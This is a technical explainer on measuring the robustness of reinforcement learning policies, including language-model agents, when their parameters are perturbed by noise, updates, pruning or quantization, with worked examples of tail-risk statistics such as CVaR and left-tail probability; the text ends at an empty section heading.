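# Robustness evaluation of reinforcement learning policies under parameter perturbation

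## How policies are scored and how their parameters are perturbed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error: the program acts, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts to collect more reward. People usually judge the finished program by its average reward. In robustness evaluation under parameter perturbation, the evaluator also changes the program's internal numbers slightly, records the reward the changed copy collects, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Some programs collect nearly the same reward after every change, while others with the same average sometimes collect almost nothing. Researchers have applied the method to simulated walking robots, video games and, in 2026, language models that carry out household and shopping tasks in text.

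### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one sequence of these steps, from a starting state to an end state or a time limit.

In HalfCheetah, a standard test problem, the agent controls a flat, two-legged simulated body that has to run forward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the agent receives 17 numbers at each step and outputs 6 numbers between −1 and 1, which drive the body. The reward is highest at a target speed of 10, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The same terms apply outside robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), for example, the agent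 controls the heating and cooling of buildings.

The return is the total reward in one episode. Training algorithms often use a discounted return, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

The policy is the function that maps the agent's observations to actions. Here it is a neural network, which passes its input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each hidden layer. The network's parameters are the weights and constants (biases) in those sums. Together they form the vector θ, and the policy is written π_θ. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy gives probabilities from which the agent draws an action. In a language-model agent, the network is the language model, the observation is text such as a shop's results page, and the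 action is a line of text such as a search query.

Training moves θ in small steps. Each step takes a batch of recorded experience, estimates from it the direction in which θ should move to raise the return (the gradient), and goes a short way in that direction. Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, write this as

$$\theta' = u(\theta, X)$$

where u is the algorithm's update rule and X is the random batch. Two widely used algorithms, TD3 and SAC, keep a store of past experience (up to a million time steps in Rahn and colleagues' experiments) and draw 256 of those steps at random for each update. A third, PPO, collects fresh experience with the current policy. In every case another draw of X would have produced a slightly different θ'.

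### Average return and four reasons why returns vary

Researchers usually score a policy by its expected return, the average over episodes. In a typical protocol, Nisioti and colleagues run a policy for ten episodes on random seeds that training did not use, average the returns, and repeat the whole training ten times. They report the mean of the ten runs with a 95 percent bootstrap interval, computed by recalculating the mean on many random resamples of the runs. For language-model agents, the score is often a success rate. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of 500 online shopping tasks that the agent completes, averaged over three training runs.

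Returns vary around such averages for four reasons. First, each episode involves chance, because the starting position varies, the environment may respond randomly, and a stochastic policy samples its actions. Second, two training runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds end at different parameters. Third, the environment can change. For example, Nisioti and colleagues multiply ground friction by a factor between 0.2 and 5, add a constant offset to all observations, or flip the sign of the agent's actions. Fourth, the parameters of a trained policy can change while the task stays the same. Perturbation tests isolate this last effect by holding everything else as constant as possible.

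Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, sort the causes differently, into randomness from the environment and randomness from the learning algorithm, such as the choice of batch. Algorithmic randomness shifts a policy's parameters very slightly in a single update, but it accumulates over a whole run, so two runs that began alike can end far apart. Comparing runs therefore cannot replace a perturbation test. Ten runs might finish with almost identical average returns even though all ten policies would fail after a small change to their parameters.

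The distribution of returns under perturbation also differs from the one that distributional reinforcement learning models. Even a fixed policy produces a distribution of returns if the environment is random, and distributional algorithms train a network to predict it. Jabs and colleagues write it as Z^π(s, a), the random return that follows action a in state s under policy π. It reflects chance in the environment while θ stays fixed, whereas a perturbation test varies θ itself. If the simulator, the starting state and the policy are all deterministic, Z^π(s, a) is a single value, even if the return changes greatly when θ does. In a dice game, a policy's returns may vary widely but hardly depend on small changes to θ.

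### The return landscape

Rahn and colleagues removed chance within the episode altogether. They used deterministic policies in a simulator whose next state f(s, a) follows exactly from the current state and action, and they started every episode from one reference state s_I. The return then depends on θ alone:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_1 = s_I,\quad a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t),\quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

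Rahn and colleagues call the mapping from θ to R(θ) the return landscape; some papers call it the reward surface. If a policy had only two parameters, one could draw this landscape as terrain, with the return as height. Real policies have thousands of parameters or more, so any picture shows only a thin slice. The parameter settings close to a given θ form its neighborhood, which is noisy if returns vary widely within it. A single starting state might be unusual, so Rahn and colleagues also started episodes from other states that the agent had visited in training, and found failures after small updates there too.

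When the environment or the policy is random, R(θ) must be an average over episodes, and its estimate still has some random error. A success rate near one half on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so smaller gaps between two perturbed copies may be due to chance.

Now let ξ be a random perturbation from some distribution ν, and let θ^ξ be the parameters after it. The return distribution under perturbation is the distribution of R(θ^ξ) as ξ varies. It belongs to the policy and to ν together: the same policy has a different distribution under larger noise, or under noise of another kind. In the special case where each perturbation is one training update from a fresh random batch, Rahn and colleagues speak of the post-update return distribution,

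$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = R(u(\theta, X)), \qquad X \sim P$$

where P depends on the algorithm. This special case involves more than the policy network. For TD3 or SAC the update also depends on the stored experience, on a second network that estimates future reward, and on running averages inside the optimizer. Two identical policies with different training histories can therefore have different post-update distributions. Random noise needs only the network.

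### Kinds of perturbation

The simplest perturbation adds independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every parameter, giving θ + σε with ε drawn from N(0, I). This noise is isotropic, meaning it favors no direction. Evolution strategies (ES), which train without gradient steps, also use it to create many noisy copies of a policy, then evaluate the copies and move θ toward the better ones.

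A fixed σ causes trouble in networks built on the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiply all the weights and biases that feed a hidden layer by ten, divide the weights that lead out of it by ten, and the network computes exactly the same function. But noise of fixed size is now ten times smaller relative to the incoming weights and ten times larger relative to the outgoing ones, so one and the same policy can look robust or fragile depending on how its weights happen to be scaled. Nisioti and colleagues therefore scale the noise to the norm (the Euclidean length) of each weight matrix or bias vector θ_ℓ:

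$$\tilde\theta_\ell = \theta_\ell + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta_\ell\rVert\,\frac{\xi_\ell}{\lVert\xi_\ell\rVert}$$

Here ξ_ℓ is Gaussian noise and ε sets its relative size; at ε = 0.1, every matrix moves by a tenth of its norm. This does not remove the effect of every rescaling, since single units can be rescaled as well as whole layers. It is also the wrong correction for networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function without the rescaling property, because it gives more noise to policies with larger weights. Nisioti and colleagues found that PPO's weights were eight times as large as those of ES on HalfCheetah but 1/26 as large on Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles. For these tanh networks, they went back to equal noise on every weight.

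Multiplicative noise changes a quantity in proportion to its size. Wang and colleagues multiply the output of each hidden unit in a language model's feed-forward layers by 1 + ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²) and σ between 0.02 and 0.20. The code doesn't change the weights, but scaling a unit's output has the same effect as scaling the corresponding column of the next weight matrix, so this is still a parameter perturbation.

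Unlike random noise, a gradient step moves the parameters in a direction that the algorithm estimates will improve the policy, though the step varies with the batch. A collapse after such a step is therefore more troubling than one after random noise of the same length, and it also happens in ordinary training.

Parameters can also be perturbed in a worst-case direction instead of a random one. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method, computes the gradient g of the training loss and moves the parameters θ a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. This is far harsher than random noise of equal length, because in d dimensions a random vector typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any fixed direction, or 1/268 for 72,000 parameters. When Wang and colleagues applied SAM to hidden units during training, performance collapsed at ρ = 0.1,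 and they had to reduce ρ to 0.005. The step is the worst one only for the training loss, and only to a first approximation, so the return might fall faster in some other direction.

Pruning sets parameters to zero. Structured pruning removes whole units, starting with those that have the lowest importance scores, and Wang and colleagues remove 5 to 20 percent of the hidden units this way. Unstructured pruning removes single weights. For this they use SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

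Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Wang and colleagues split the weights into groups of 128 and round each weight to the nearest multiple of

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1} - 1}$$

where b is the number of bits and the maximum runs over the group. At 8 bits there are 127 steps between zero and the largest weight, at 6 bits 31, and at 4 bits only 7. Rounding can thus shift a weight by at most 0.4, 1.6 or 7.1 percent of the largest weight in its group.

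Under these rules, a policy has exactly one pruned copy at each pruning level and one rounded copy at each bit width, so there is no distribution over copies to estimate. An evaluator can plot the score against compression strength, with any spread coming from separate training runs.

### The size of one update

A deterministic HalfCheetah policy with two hidden layers of 256 units, the layer sizes in Rahn and colleagues' experiments, has 71,942 parameters. The first layer has 17 × 256 weights and 256 biases, or 4,608 parameters. The second has 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792, and the output layer has 256 × 6 + 6 = 1,542.

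TD3, SAC and PPO all computed their steps in those experiments with Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Adam changes each parameter by

$$\Delta = -\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

where α is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of recent gradients for that parameter and v̂ is a running average of their squares. If recent gradients agree, the ratio is close to 1 or −1; if they contradict one another, it is close to 0. So a parameter moves by roughly α at most. Kingma and Ba note an exception for a parameter whose gradient had been zero at every earlier step, and with the usual settings that parameter can move by about 3.2α.

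Rahn and colleagues trained TD3 and SAC with a learning rate of α = 0.0003. If all 71,942 parameters moved by α, the step would have a Euclidean length of 0.0003 × √71,942, or about 0.08. Real steps are often shorter because gradients tend to cancel as training approaches an optimum.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.0003 has the same length as a full Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0003, about 0.08, and with so many coordinates the length barely varies between draws. The noise is therefore a convenient substitute for an update, although it doesn't tend to follow the gradient. Rahn and colleagues used it on policies they had made by blending the parameters of two trained ones, which have no training history of their own from which to compute a step. They presumably chose 0.0003 to match the learning rate for TD3 and SAC. Their PPO runs used a learning rate of 0.0026, at which a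 full Adam step would be nearly nine times as long.

Other experiments use much larger perturbations. If the weights of the middle layer have a standard deviation of 1/16, a common starting value for a layer with 256 inputs, that layer has a norm of 16, and noise at 0.0003 changes it by about half a percent. Nisioti and colleagues' standard radius of ε = 0.1 is twenty times that. They train ES on HalfCheetah with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.04, more than a hundred times 0.0003. A policy that still performs well after one training update may well fail under perturbations this large, so a robustness figure means little unless the kind and size of the perturbation are reported with it.

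### Why the parameters change

A score at θ describes one point of the landscape, and many policies do not stay at that point. Their parameters change with every update during training, and training may resume later on a new task. Rahn and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of returns around θ represents a policy's performance better than the return at θ does. A language model's parameters may also change for deployment. Wang and colleagues point out that operators prune or quantize these models to reduce the cost of running them, and the deployed model may also run at a different numerical precision from the one used in training.

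This argument does not apply to a policy that its operators freeze and run exactly as trained, and the return at θ is the right score for such a policy. Sensitivity to parameter changes would then matter only if it accompanied sensitivity to other changes, such as a slippery floor or a worn joint. Rahn and colleagues suggest that this link is possible, but the definitions do not guarantee it.

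## Estimating the distribution and computing tail risk and failure rate

Nobody can try every possible perturbation, so an evaluator estimates the return distribution under perturbation from a sample of perturbed copies. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint and freeze its parameters θ. If the perturbations are training updates, freeze the rest of the training state too.
2. Choose the kind and size of the perturbation.
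3. Draw N perturbations independently and apply each one to the original θ. Perturbing a copy of a copy would let the parameters drift away from the policy under test.
4. Run every copy from the same starting state and record its return.
5. Compute statistics from the N returns, and bootstrap them to see how far off they might be.

To bootstrap a statistic, the evaluator recomputes it on perhaps 1,000 random resamples of the N returns, drawn with replacement, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as a confidence interval.

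Rahn and colleagues used N = 1,000 for each of 600 policies, with episodes of 1,000 time steps and 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Each policy therefore required a million simulated steps, as many as they used for an entire training run of TD3 or SAC. This was feasible because they mostly used Brax, a physics simulator that runs many episodes in parallel. Jabs and colleagues drew 10,000 batches per task for one of their measurements, but they expect direct estimation to become intractable for long or high-dimensional tasks.

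### Mean, standard deviation and skewness

Four hypothetical policies help compare the statistics. Policy A returns 3,000 on every perturbed copy. Policy B returns 3,150 on 95 percent of copies and 150 on the other 5 percent. Policy C always returns 150. Policy D reflects B's returns around 3,000, so it returns 2,850 on 95 percent of copies and 5,850 on the other 5 percent.

| Statistic | A | B | C | D |
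|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 654 | 0 | 654 |
| Skewness | undefined | −4.1 | undefined | 4.1 |
| Left-tail probability | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate (return below 1,000) | 0% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% CVaR | 3,000 | 1,650 | 150 | 2,850 |
| 1% CVaR | 3,000 | 150 | 150 | 2,850 |

Write R for the return of a randomly perturbed copy. The mean μ, standard deviation σ and skewness are

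$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[R], \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^2]}, \qquad \text{skewness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}$$

In B, 95 percent of copies lie 150 above the mean and 5 percent lie 2,850 below it. The variance is therefore 0.95 × 150² + 0.05 × 2,850² = 427,500, and the standard deviation is about 654. The failing copies account for 95 percent of the variance.

The standard deviation separates B from A, but not from D, which has rare, unusually good copies. Jabs and colleagues measure stability by the standard deviation alone, so a lower figure in their results could in principle mean fewer unusually good copies rather than fewer collapses. Kurtosis, the analogous statistic with fourth powers, doesn't separate B from D either. It is about 18 for both, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

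Skewness does distinguish B from D, since it is negative when the long tail is on the low side, but its size is hard to interpret. With only two possible returns, skewness depends on how often the lower one occurs and not on how low it is. If B's failing copies returned 3,100 instead of 150, their shortfall would be too small to worry about, but the skewness would still be −4.1. Skewness also becomes more extreme as failures become rarer, reaching −31.6 for one failing copy among 1,000 otherwise identical ones. Rahn and colleagues also found that they could not interpret skewness directly as a number, and introduced another statistic for the tail.

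### Left-tail probability and failure rate

The left-tail probability (LTP) is the share of copies whose return is below a fraction c of the mode, which is the most common return:

$$\mathrm{LTP}_c = P\big[\,0 \le R < c\cdot \mathrm{mode}(R)\,\big]$$

Rahn and colleagues set c to 1/2. They measure drops from the mode because the mean may not reflect what most copies do. For instance, no copy of B returns its mean of 3,000. The threshold is a fraction of each policy's own usual return, so they can compare policies whose returns differ widely.

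Real returns are rarely exactly equal, so Rahn and colleagues sort them into a histogram of 100 bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin as the mode. If the bins span B's recorded returns, each is 30 wide and the fullest covers 3,120 to 3,150, so the mode is 3,135. The 5 percent of copies that return 150 fall below half the mode, which is 1,567.5.

Policy C has the same LTP as A, zero, because a policy that always does badly cannot fall far below its usual return. Ranking policies by LTP alone would therefore put C ahead of B.

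A plain failure rate avoids this problem. The evaluator fixes a threshold in advance, say a return of 1,000, and calculates the percentage of copies that fall below it, which is 0 for A, 5 for B and 100 for C. In tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, the task itself defines failure. For a walking robot, the evaluator has to choose the threshold, and one that suits one robot won't suit another.

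Wang and colleagues call a policy robust if, with probability at least 1 − β, a perturbed copy returns at least the average over perturbed copies minus a tolerance ε. At β = 5 percent, B meets this definition with a tolerance of 1,000, and C meets it with no tolerance. But a policy that returns 3,000 as trained and 150 after every perturbation would also meet it with no tolerance, and its LTP would also be zero. An evaluator should therefore also record the return of the unperturbed policy. Wang and colleagues do this in their experiments by reporting the share of the original success rate that remains after each perturbation.

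LTP can also depend heavily on the number of histogram bins used to estimate the mode. Suppose 5 percent of a policy's copies fall over at once and all return 200, while the other 95 percent return values spread evenly between 2,000 and 4,000. With 100 bins, the bin at 200 holds 5 percent of the copies and the bins in the upper range hold less than 2 percent each, so the mode is about 219 and the LTP is zero. With 20 bins, most bins in the upper range hold about 9 percent each, so the mode lies among them and the LTP is 5 percent. The number of bins has little effect when the returns form a single narrow peak.

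When a distribution has two peaks of similar height, a small change in the policy can change the LTP sharply, however the returns are binned. If 52 percent of copies return about 3,000 and 48 percent about 1,000, the LTP is 48 percent. If a slightly worse policy reverses those shares, the mode drops to 1,000 and the LTP to zero. Rahn and colleagues found distributions of varied shapes when they perturbed policies for four Atari games, and they note that LTP does not necessarily describe such distributions well.

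Negative returns cause a separate problem for LTP. If the mode is −100, half of it is −50, which is higher than the mode, and no return can be both above zero and below −50, as the formula requires. Rahn and colleagues acknowledge that LTP isn't properly defined for the few policies in their sample with negative returns. Even when the mode is positive, the formula leaves out failing copies with returns below zero.

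They suggest that the idea extends to any return with a lower limit, presumably by measuring from that limit instead of from zero. The LTP then depends on the choice of zero point. Adding 3,000 to every return of B, for example, changes the two values to 6,150 and 3,150. Half the mode is now about 3,075, so no copy falls below it and the LTP drops from 5 percent to zero, although the gap between good and bad copies stays the same. The same shift leaves the standard deviation and skewness unchanged and raises CVaR by 3,000.

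### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk at level α, or α-CVaR, is the average return among the worst fraction α of copies. To estimate it, sort the N returns and average the αN lowest. With 1,000 copies of B, the 10% CVaR is the average of the 100 lowest returns. About 50 of these are 150 and the rest are 3,150, so the average is about 1,650. The 1% CVaR is the average of the ten lowest returns, which is 150.

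Published CVaR formulas need care when many copies have the same return. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile, the return that separates the lowest α share from the rest. For B, the 10% quantile is 3,150 and every copy is at or below it, so this definition gives the mean return of all copies, 3,000.

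*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds up all the returns at or below the quantile and divides by the number of copies that should be in the tail. For 1,000 copies of B, that is 3,000,000 divided by 100, or 30,000, which is more than nine times the best return. Both formulas work when no two returns are equal, but ties are common in games with small whole-number scores and in tasks with only success or failure. Averaging a fixed number of the lowest returns handles ties correctly.

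So does a formula that Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give for costs, where the bad tail is the high one. Turned around for returns, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\eta}\Big(\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \eta - R)\big]\Big)$$

For B at α = 10%, the maximum is at η = 3,150, which gives 3,150 − 10 × 0.05 × 3,000 = 1,650. The meaning of α also varies between papers. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, α = 0 gives the plain mean, so the 10% CVaR in the table above would be the CVaR at α = 0.9.

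CVaR correctly ranks A first and C last. Rahn and colleagues chose it over LTP to decide which training updates to reject, because very poor policies can have an LTP of zero and because CVaR distinguishes policies with equal LTP by how bad their failures are.

The level α sets how much weight the tail gets. CVaR equals the mean at 100 percent and the return of the single worst copy at a level close to zero. When Rahn and colleagues ranked policies by 1% CVaR, only those with both high returns and low LTP ranked well, while 10% CVaR was less strict. The choice of α can reverse a ranking, since a policy that returned 1,600 on every copy would rank just below B at 10 percent and far above it at 1 percent.

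CVaR doesn't show how often copies fail. B's 10% CVaR of 1,650 could also come from a policy whose worst 10 percent of copies all return 1,650, with none collapsing to 150. CVaR is also in units of return, so figures from different tasks are not comparable. Reporting a failure rate alongside CVaR solves at least the first problem.

### Sampling error

The figures in the table are exact, as if the evaluator had run infinitely many copies. With N copies, a failure rate p has a standard error of

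$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

and the same holds for an LTP if the mode is clear. For B and N = 1,000 this is about 0.7 percentage points, so an evaluator would usually measure something between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. With 100 copies the standard error is 2.2 points.

CVaR is much noisier than the mean because it averages fewer returns. With 1,000 copies of B, the mean return has a standard error of about 21. The 10% CVaR is the average of the 100 lowest returns, so each additional failing copy replaces a return of 3,150 with one of 150 and lowers the CVaR by 30. The number of failing copies has a standard deviation of about 7 across tests, so the CVaR has a standard error of about 207, ten times that of the mean.

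The CVaR estimate can also be too optimistic on average when the level is small. If a policy like B failed on 1 percent of copies instead of 5, its true 1% CVaR would be 150. The evaluator averages the ten lowest of 1,000 returns, but often fewer than ten copies fail, so the average includes some returns of 3,150. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimate averages about 520. Tangri and Calliess describe a related difficulty for the costs that an agent incurs over an episode, where estimates based on counting violations and estimates of CVaR both become unstable when the permitted failure probability is small.

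A test in which no copy fails does not show that the true failure rate p is zero. The chance of seeing no failures in N copies is (1 − p)^N, and setting this to 5 percent with N = 1,000 gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 0.3 percent. Bootstrapping cannot provide this bound, because every resample contains only successes and the interval runs from zero to zero.

If a policy fails on 0.1 percent of copies, an evaluator needs to test about 3,000 copies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. With 1,000 copies the chance is 63 percent, so about 37 of every 100 such policies would show no failures. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) would take about 100,000 copies. A test with 1,000 copies can therefore distinguish a failure rate of 5 percent from one of 1 percent, but not 0.1 percent from zero.

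An evaluator who tests many checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest estimated LTP will tend to pick one that was lucky in its draws, so its estimate will tend to be too low. The chosen checkpoint needs a second test with fresh perturbations.

### When each return is itself noisy

So far each copy has had one exact return. If the evaluator has to average m random episodes per copy instead, the variance of the recorded averages has two parts:

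$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{recorded}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\xi}\big[R(\theta^{\xi})\big] + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[s^2(\xi)\big]$$

Here R(θ^ξ) is the expected return of the copy with perturbation ξ, and s²(ξ) is the variance of that copy's return across episodes. Only the first term measures sensitivity to the parameters.

A robot might slip in 5 percent of episodes regardless of its parameters, returning 150 when it slips and 3,150 when it doesn't. With one episode per copy, its returns have the same distribution as policy B's, and running more copies doesn't help distinguish the two. Running 20 episodes per copy does, because the slipping robot's per-copy averages then have a mean of about 3,000 and a standard deviation of 146, while each of B's copies still averages either 3,150 or 150.

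An evaluator can correct the standard deviation by estimating s² from the spread within each copy and subtracting its contribution. LTP and CVaR cannot be corrected as easily. Giving every copy the same random seeds removes some of the noise from the comparison, but the result then applies only to those seeds. For a language-model agent scored on 500 tasks, a standard deviation of two percentage points between the copies' success rates may come entirely from this noise.

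### Cantelli's inequality

Tails take thousands of copies to measure, so it is natural to ask what the mean and standard deviation already imply about them. Cantelli's inequality gives the answer. For any distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and any t > 0,

$$P(R \le \mu - t) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof. Let Z = (μ − R)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and let v = t/σ. Whenever Z ≥ v, (1 + vZ)² is at least (1 + v²)². Since the mean of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + v², Markov's inequality bounds the probability that Z ≥ v by (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²), which is the inequality above.

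Setting the right-hand side to β and solving for t shows that at most a share β of copies can return

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

or less. For B and β = 5 percent, the square root is √19 ≈ 4.36, and 3,000 − 4.36 × 654 = 150. Exactly 5 percent of B's copies do return 150, so B attains the bound. Ion and colleagues prove that for each level only one distribution does, and that it has just two possible values. At the 5 percent level, with B's mean and standard deviation, that distribution is B itself.

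*Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) derives the corresponding worst-case quantile, and Tangri and Calliess note that the worst-case CVaR equals it. A policy with a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 654 therefore cannot have a 5% CVaR below 150.

Assuming a normal distribution would be a serious mistake here. A normal distribution with B's mean and standard deviation would have fewer than one copy in 100,000 at 150 or below. Tangri and Calliess report that a normal tail understated the risk in their own experiments. Ion and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for distributions with a single peak, which would reduce the 5 percent bound to 2.2 percent. But the tighter bound does not apply to a policy whose copies either work or collapse, because its distribution has two peaks.

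At the 1 percent level, the inequality gives a bound of −3,505 for B, which is uninformative if returns cannot be negative. It gives the same bounds for D, even though none of D's copies fail. It also requires the true mean and variance. If a sample of 1,000 copies of a policy includes none of the rare failures and every copy returns 3,150, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula appears to rule out failure.

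Wang and colleagues instead use the inequality in theory, applying it to the improvement that one training update brings to each perturbed copy. To guarantee that at least 95 percent of copies improve, the average improvement must be at least 4.36 times the standard deviation of the improvement across perturbations. This condition is demanding, and they conclude from it that training should keep the variance small.

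### Reliability across runs and over training

Some older reliability measures apply the same statistics to other samples. Chan and colleagues consider variation over time within a training run, across runs, and across episodes of one fixed policy. In each case they measure dispersion by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and risk by CVaR.

To measure risk over time, Chan and colleagues compute the CVaR of the changes from one evaluation to the next, and of the drawdown, which is the drop from the highest score so far. The changes between evaluations are the most similar to post-update returns. But they evaluated their simulated robots every 1,000 training steps, so each change combines many updates along a single training path. A perturbation test instead tries many alternative updates from the same point.

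Their measures across runs assess whether retraining would give a similar result, while those for a fixed policy assess how much results vary because of randomness in the environment. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses CVaR for the second purpose, computing it over repeated episodes of a trained policy.

Chan and colleagues found that the algorithms with the best typical performance are not always the most reliable. Among five algorithms for simulated robots, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but did relatively poorly on both reliability measures for a fixed policy.

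The interquartile range ignores the extremes, so Chan and colleagues pair it with CVaR. It can be misleading on its own in a perturbation test. For B, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 3,150, so the interquartile range is zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for comparing algorithms over many tasks with only a handful of training runs each. This measure drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which protects the comparison from a few outlier runs. Applied to perturbed copies, it would remove the failures that the test is meant to find, and B would score 3,150 to A's 3,000.

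They also found that, on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, median scores needed roughly 50 to 100 runs before their uncertainty became small. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs but reasonable with ten. More perturbed copies cannot make up for too few runs, because testing a thousand copies of one policy measures that policy well but still gives only one sample from the algorithm that trained it. Rahn and colleagues therefore took their policies from 20 runs of each algorithm.

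One tool from Agarwal and colleagues, the performance profile, does carry over directly. It plots, for each score τ, the share of runs that score above τ, and an evaluator can draw the same curve for perturbed copies. B's curve stays at 100 percent up to a return of 150, continues at 95 percent up to 3,150 and then drops to zero, while C's drops to zero at 150. An evaluator can read the failure rate for any threshold off the curve, and if no return is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean. The curve requires no histogram or mode, works for negative returns and for distributions with several peaks, and shifts by at most 1/N at any point because of a single unusual copy.

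## Plots of return along gradient and random directions

Before Rahn and colleagues measured post-update return distributions in 2023, researchers mostly studied the return landscape by plotting the return along one or two directions around a trained policy and judging by eye whether the surface was smooth. These plots are now obsolete as measurements of robustness because they do not estimate how often a perturbed policy fails. But they gave researchers early evidence that a good policy can lie very close to a sharp drop in return.

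### Drawing a two-dimensional slice

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots the complete landscape of a policy that balances a pendulum. This is possible because the policy has only one parameter, θ, which is multiplied by the angle from upright to give the torque at each step. The average cost is lowest near θ = −0.1, but there is also a false optimum near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the policy applies no torque.

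For a neural network, the researcher has to pick a slice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, describe the usual construction for image classifiers, and it carries over to policies. Choose two direction vectors δ and η, each with one entry per parameter, and compute

$$f(\alpha, \beta) = R(\theta + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$$

on a grid of values for α and β. The trained policy sits at the center, and the height of the surface is the return.

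Random directions need scaling, because a ReLU network can compute the same function with large or small weights. Li and colleagues draw a Gaussian vector d and rescale it unit by unit:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_{i,j}\rVert$$

Here θ_{i,j} holds the weights that feed unit j of layer i, and d_{i,j} is the matching part of d. This is called filter normalization. At α = 1 and β = 0, the change to each unit's weight vector has the same norm as the vector itself.

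They insisted on scaling because the size of the weights affects how flat the loss looks in a plot. When they plotted the loss along the straight line between a classifier trained on small batches and one trained on large batches, the small-batch solution looked much flatter. With weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the large-batch solution looked flatter instead, although the small-batch classifiers did better on new images in both cases. With filter normalization, classifiers with flatter plots had lower test error.

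### Updates on a simulated humanoid

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) plots return for a simulated humanoid trained with PPO and with TRPO, an older algorithm that limits how far one update may change the policy's behavior. One axis of each plot follows the algorithm's own update, from zero to three times its length, and the other follows a random direction. One unit on the random axis is a Gaussian vector of length 2, typically about ten times as long as the update.

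They drew the same region around one TRPO policy three times, with more data each time. With 2,000 time steps per grid point, or about 21 episodes, the surface was jagged and the returns ranged from roughly 400 to 520. With 100,000 time steps, or about 1,187 episodes, it was fairly smooth and ranged from roughly 410 to 440. The extra episodes reduce the standard error by a factor of 7.5, so most of the relief in the first plot was sampling noise. (Whether a landscape can be jagged without any sampling noise is a separate question, which needs a deterministic simulator.)

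Ilyas and colleagues also compared the return with the surrogate objective, the quantity that TRPO and PPO actually maximize. In its basic form it is

$$L(\theta) = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right]$$

where the mean runs over a batch that the old policy collected, and Â(s, a) estimates how much better action a was than the old policy's average in state s. PPO also clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move it far from 1.

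At the start of training, the surrogate and the return rose in roughly the same directions. By step 300, increasing a surrogate computed from 2,000 time steps often lowered the return. Noise in the return does not explain this, since each point's estimate used a million time steps. When the surrogate was also computed from a million time steps, TRPO's updates agreed with the return much better, but PPO's still led to lower returns.

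So a harmful update does not always come from an unlucky batch, and the average of a post-update distribution can lie below the unperturbed policy's return even if every batch is large. PPO had still raised the humanoid's return from a little over 100 to more than 500 by then.

### Symmetric pairs and entropy

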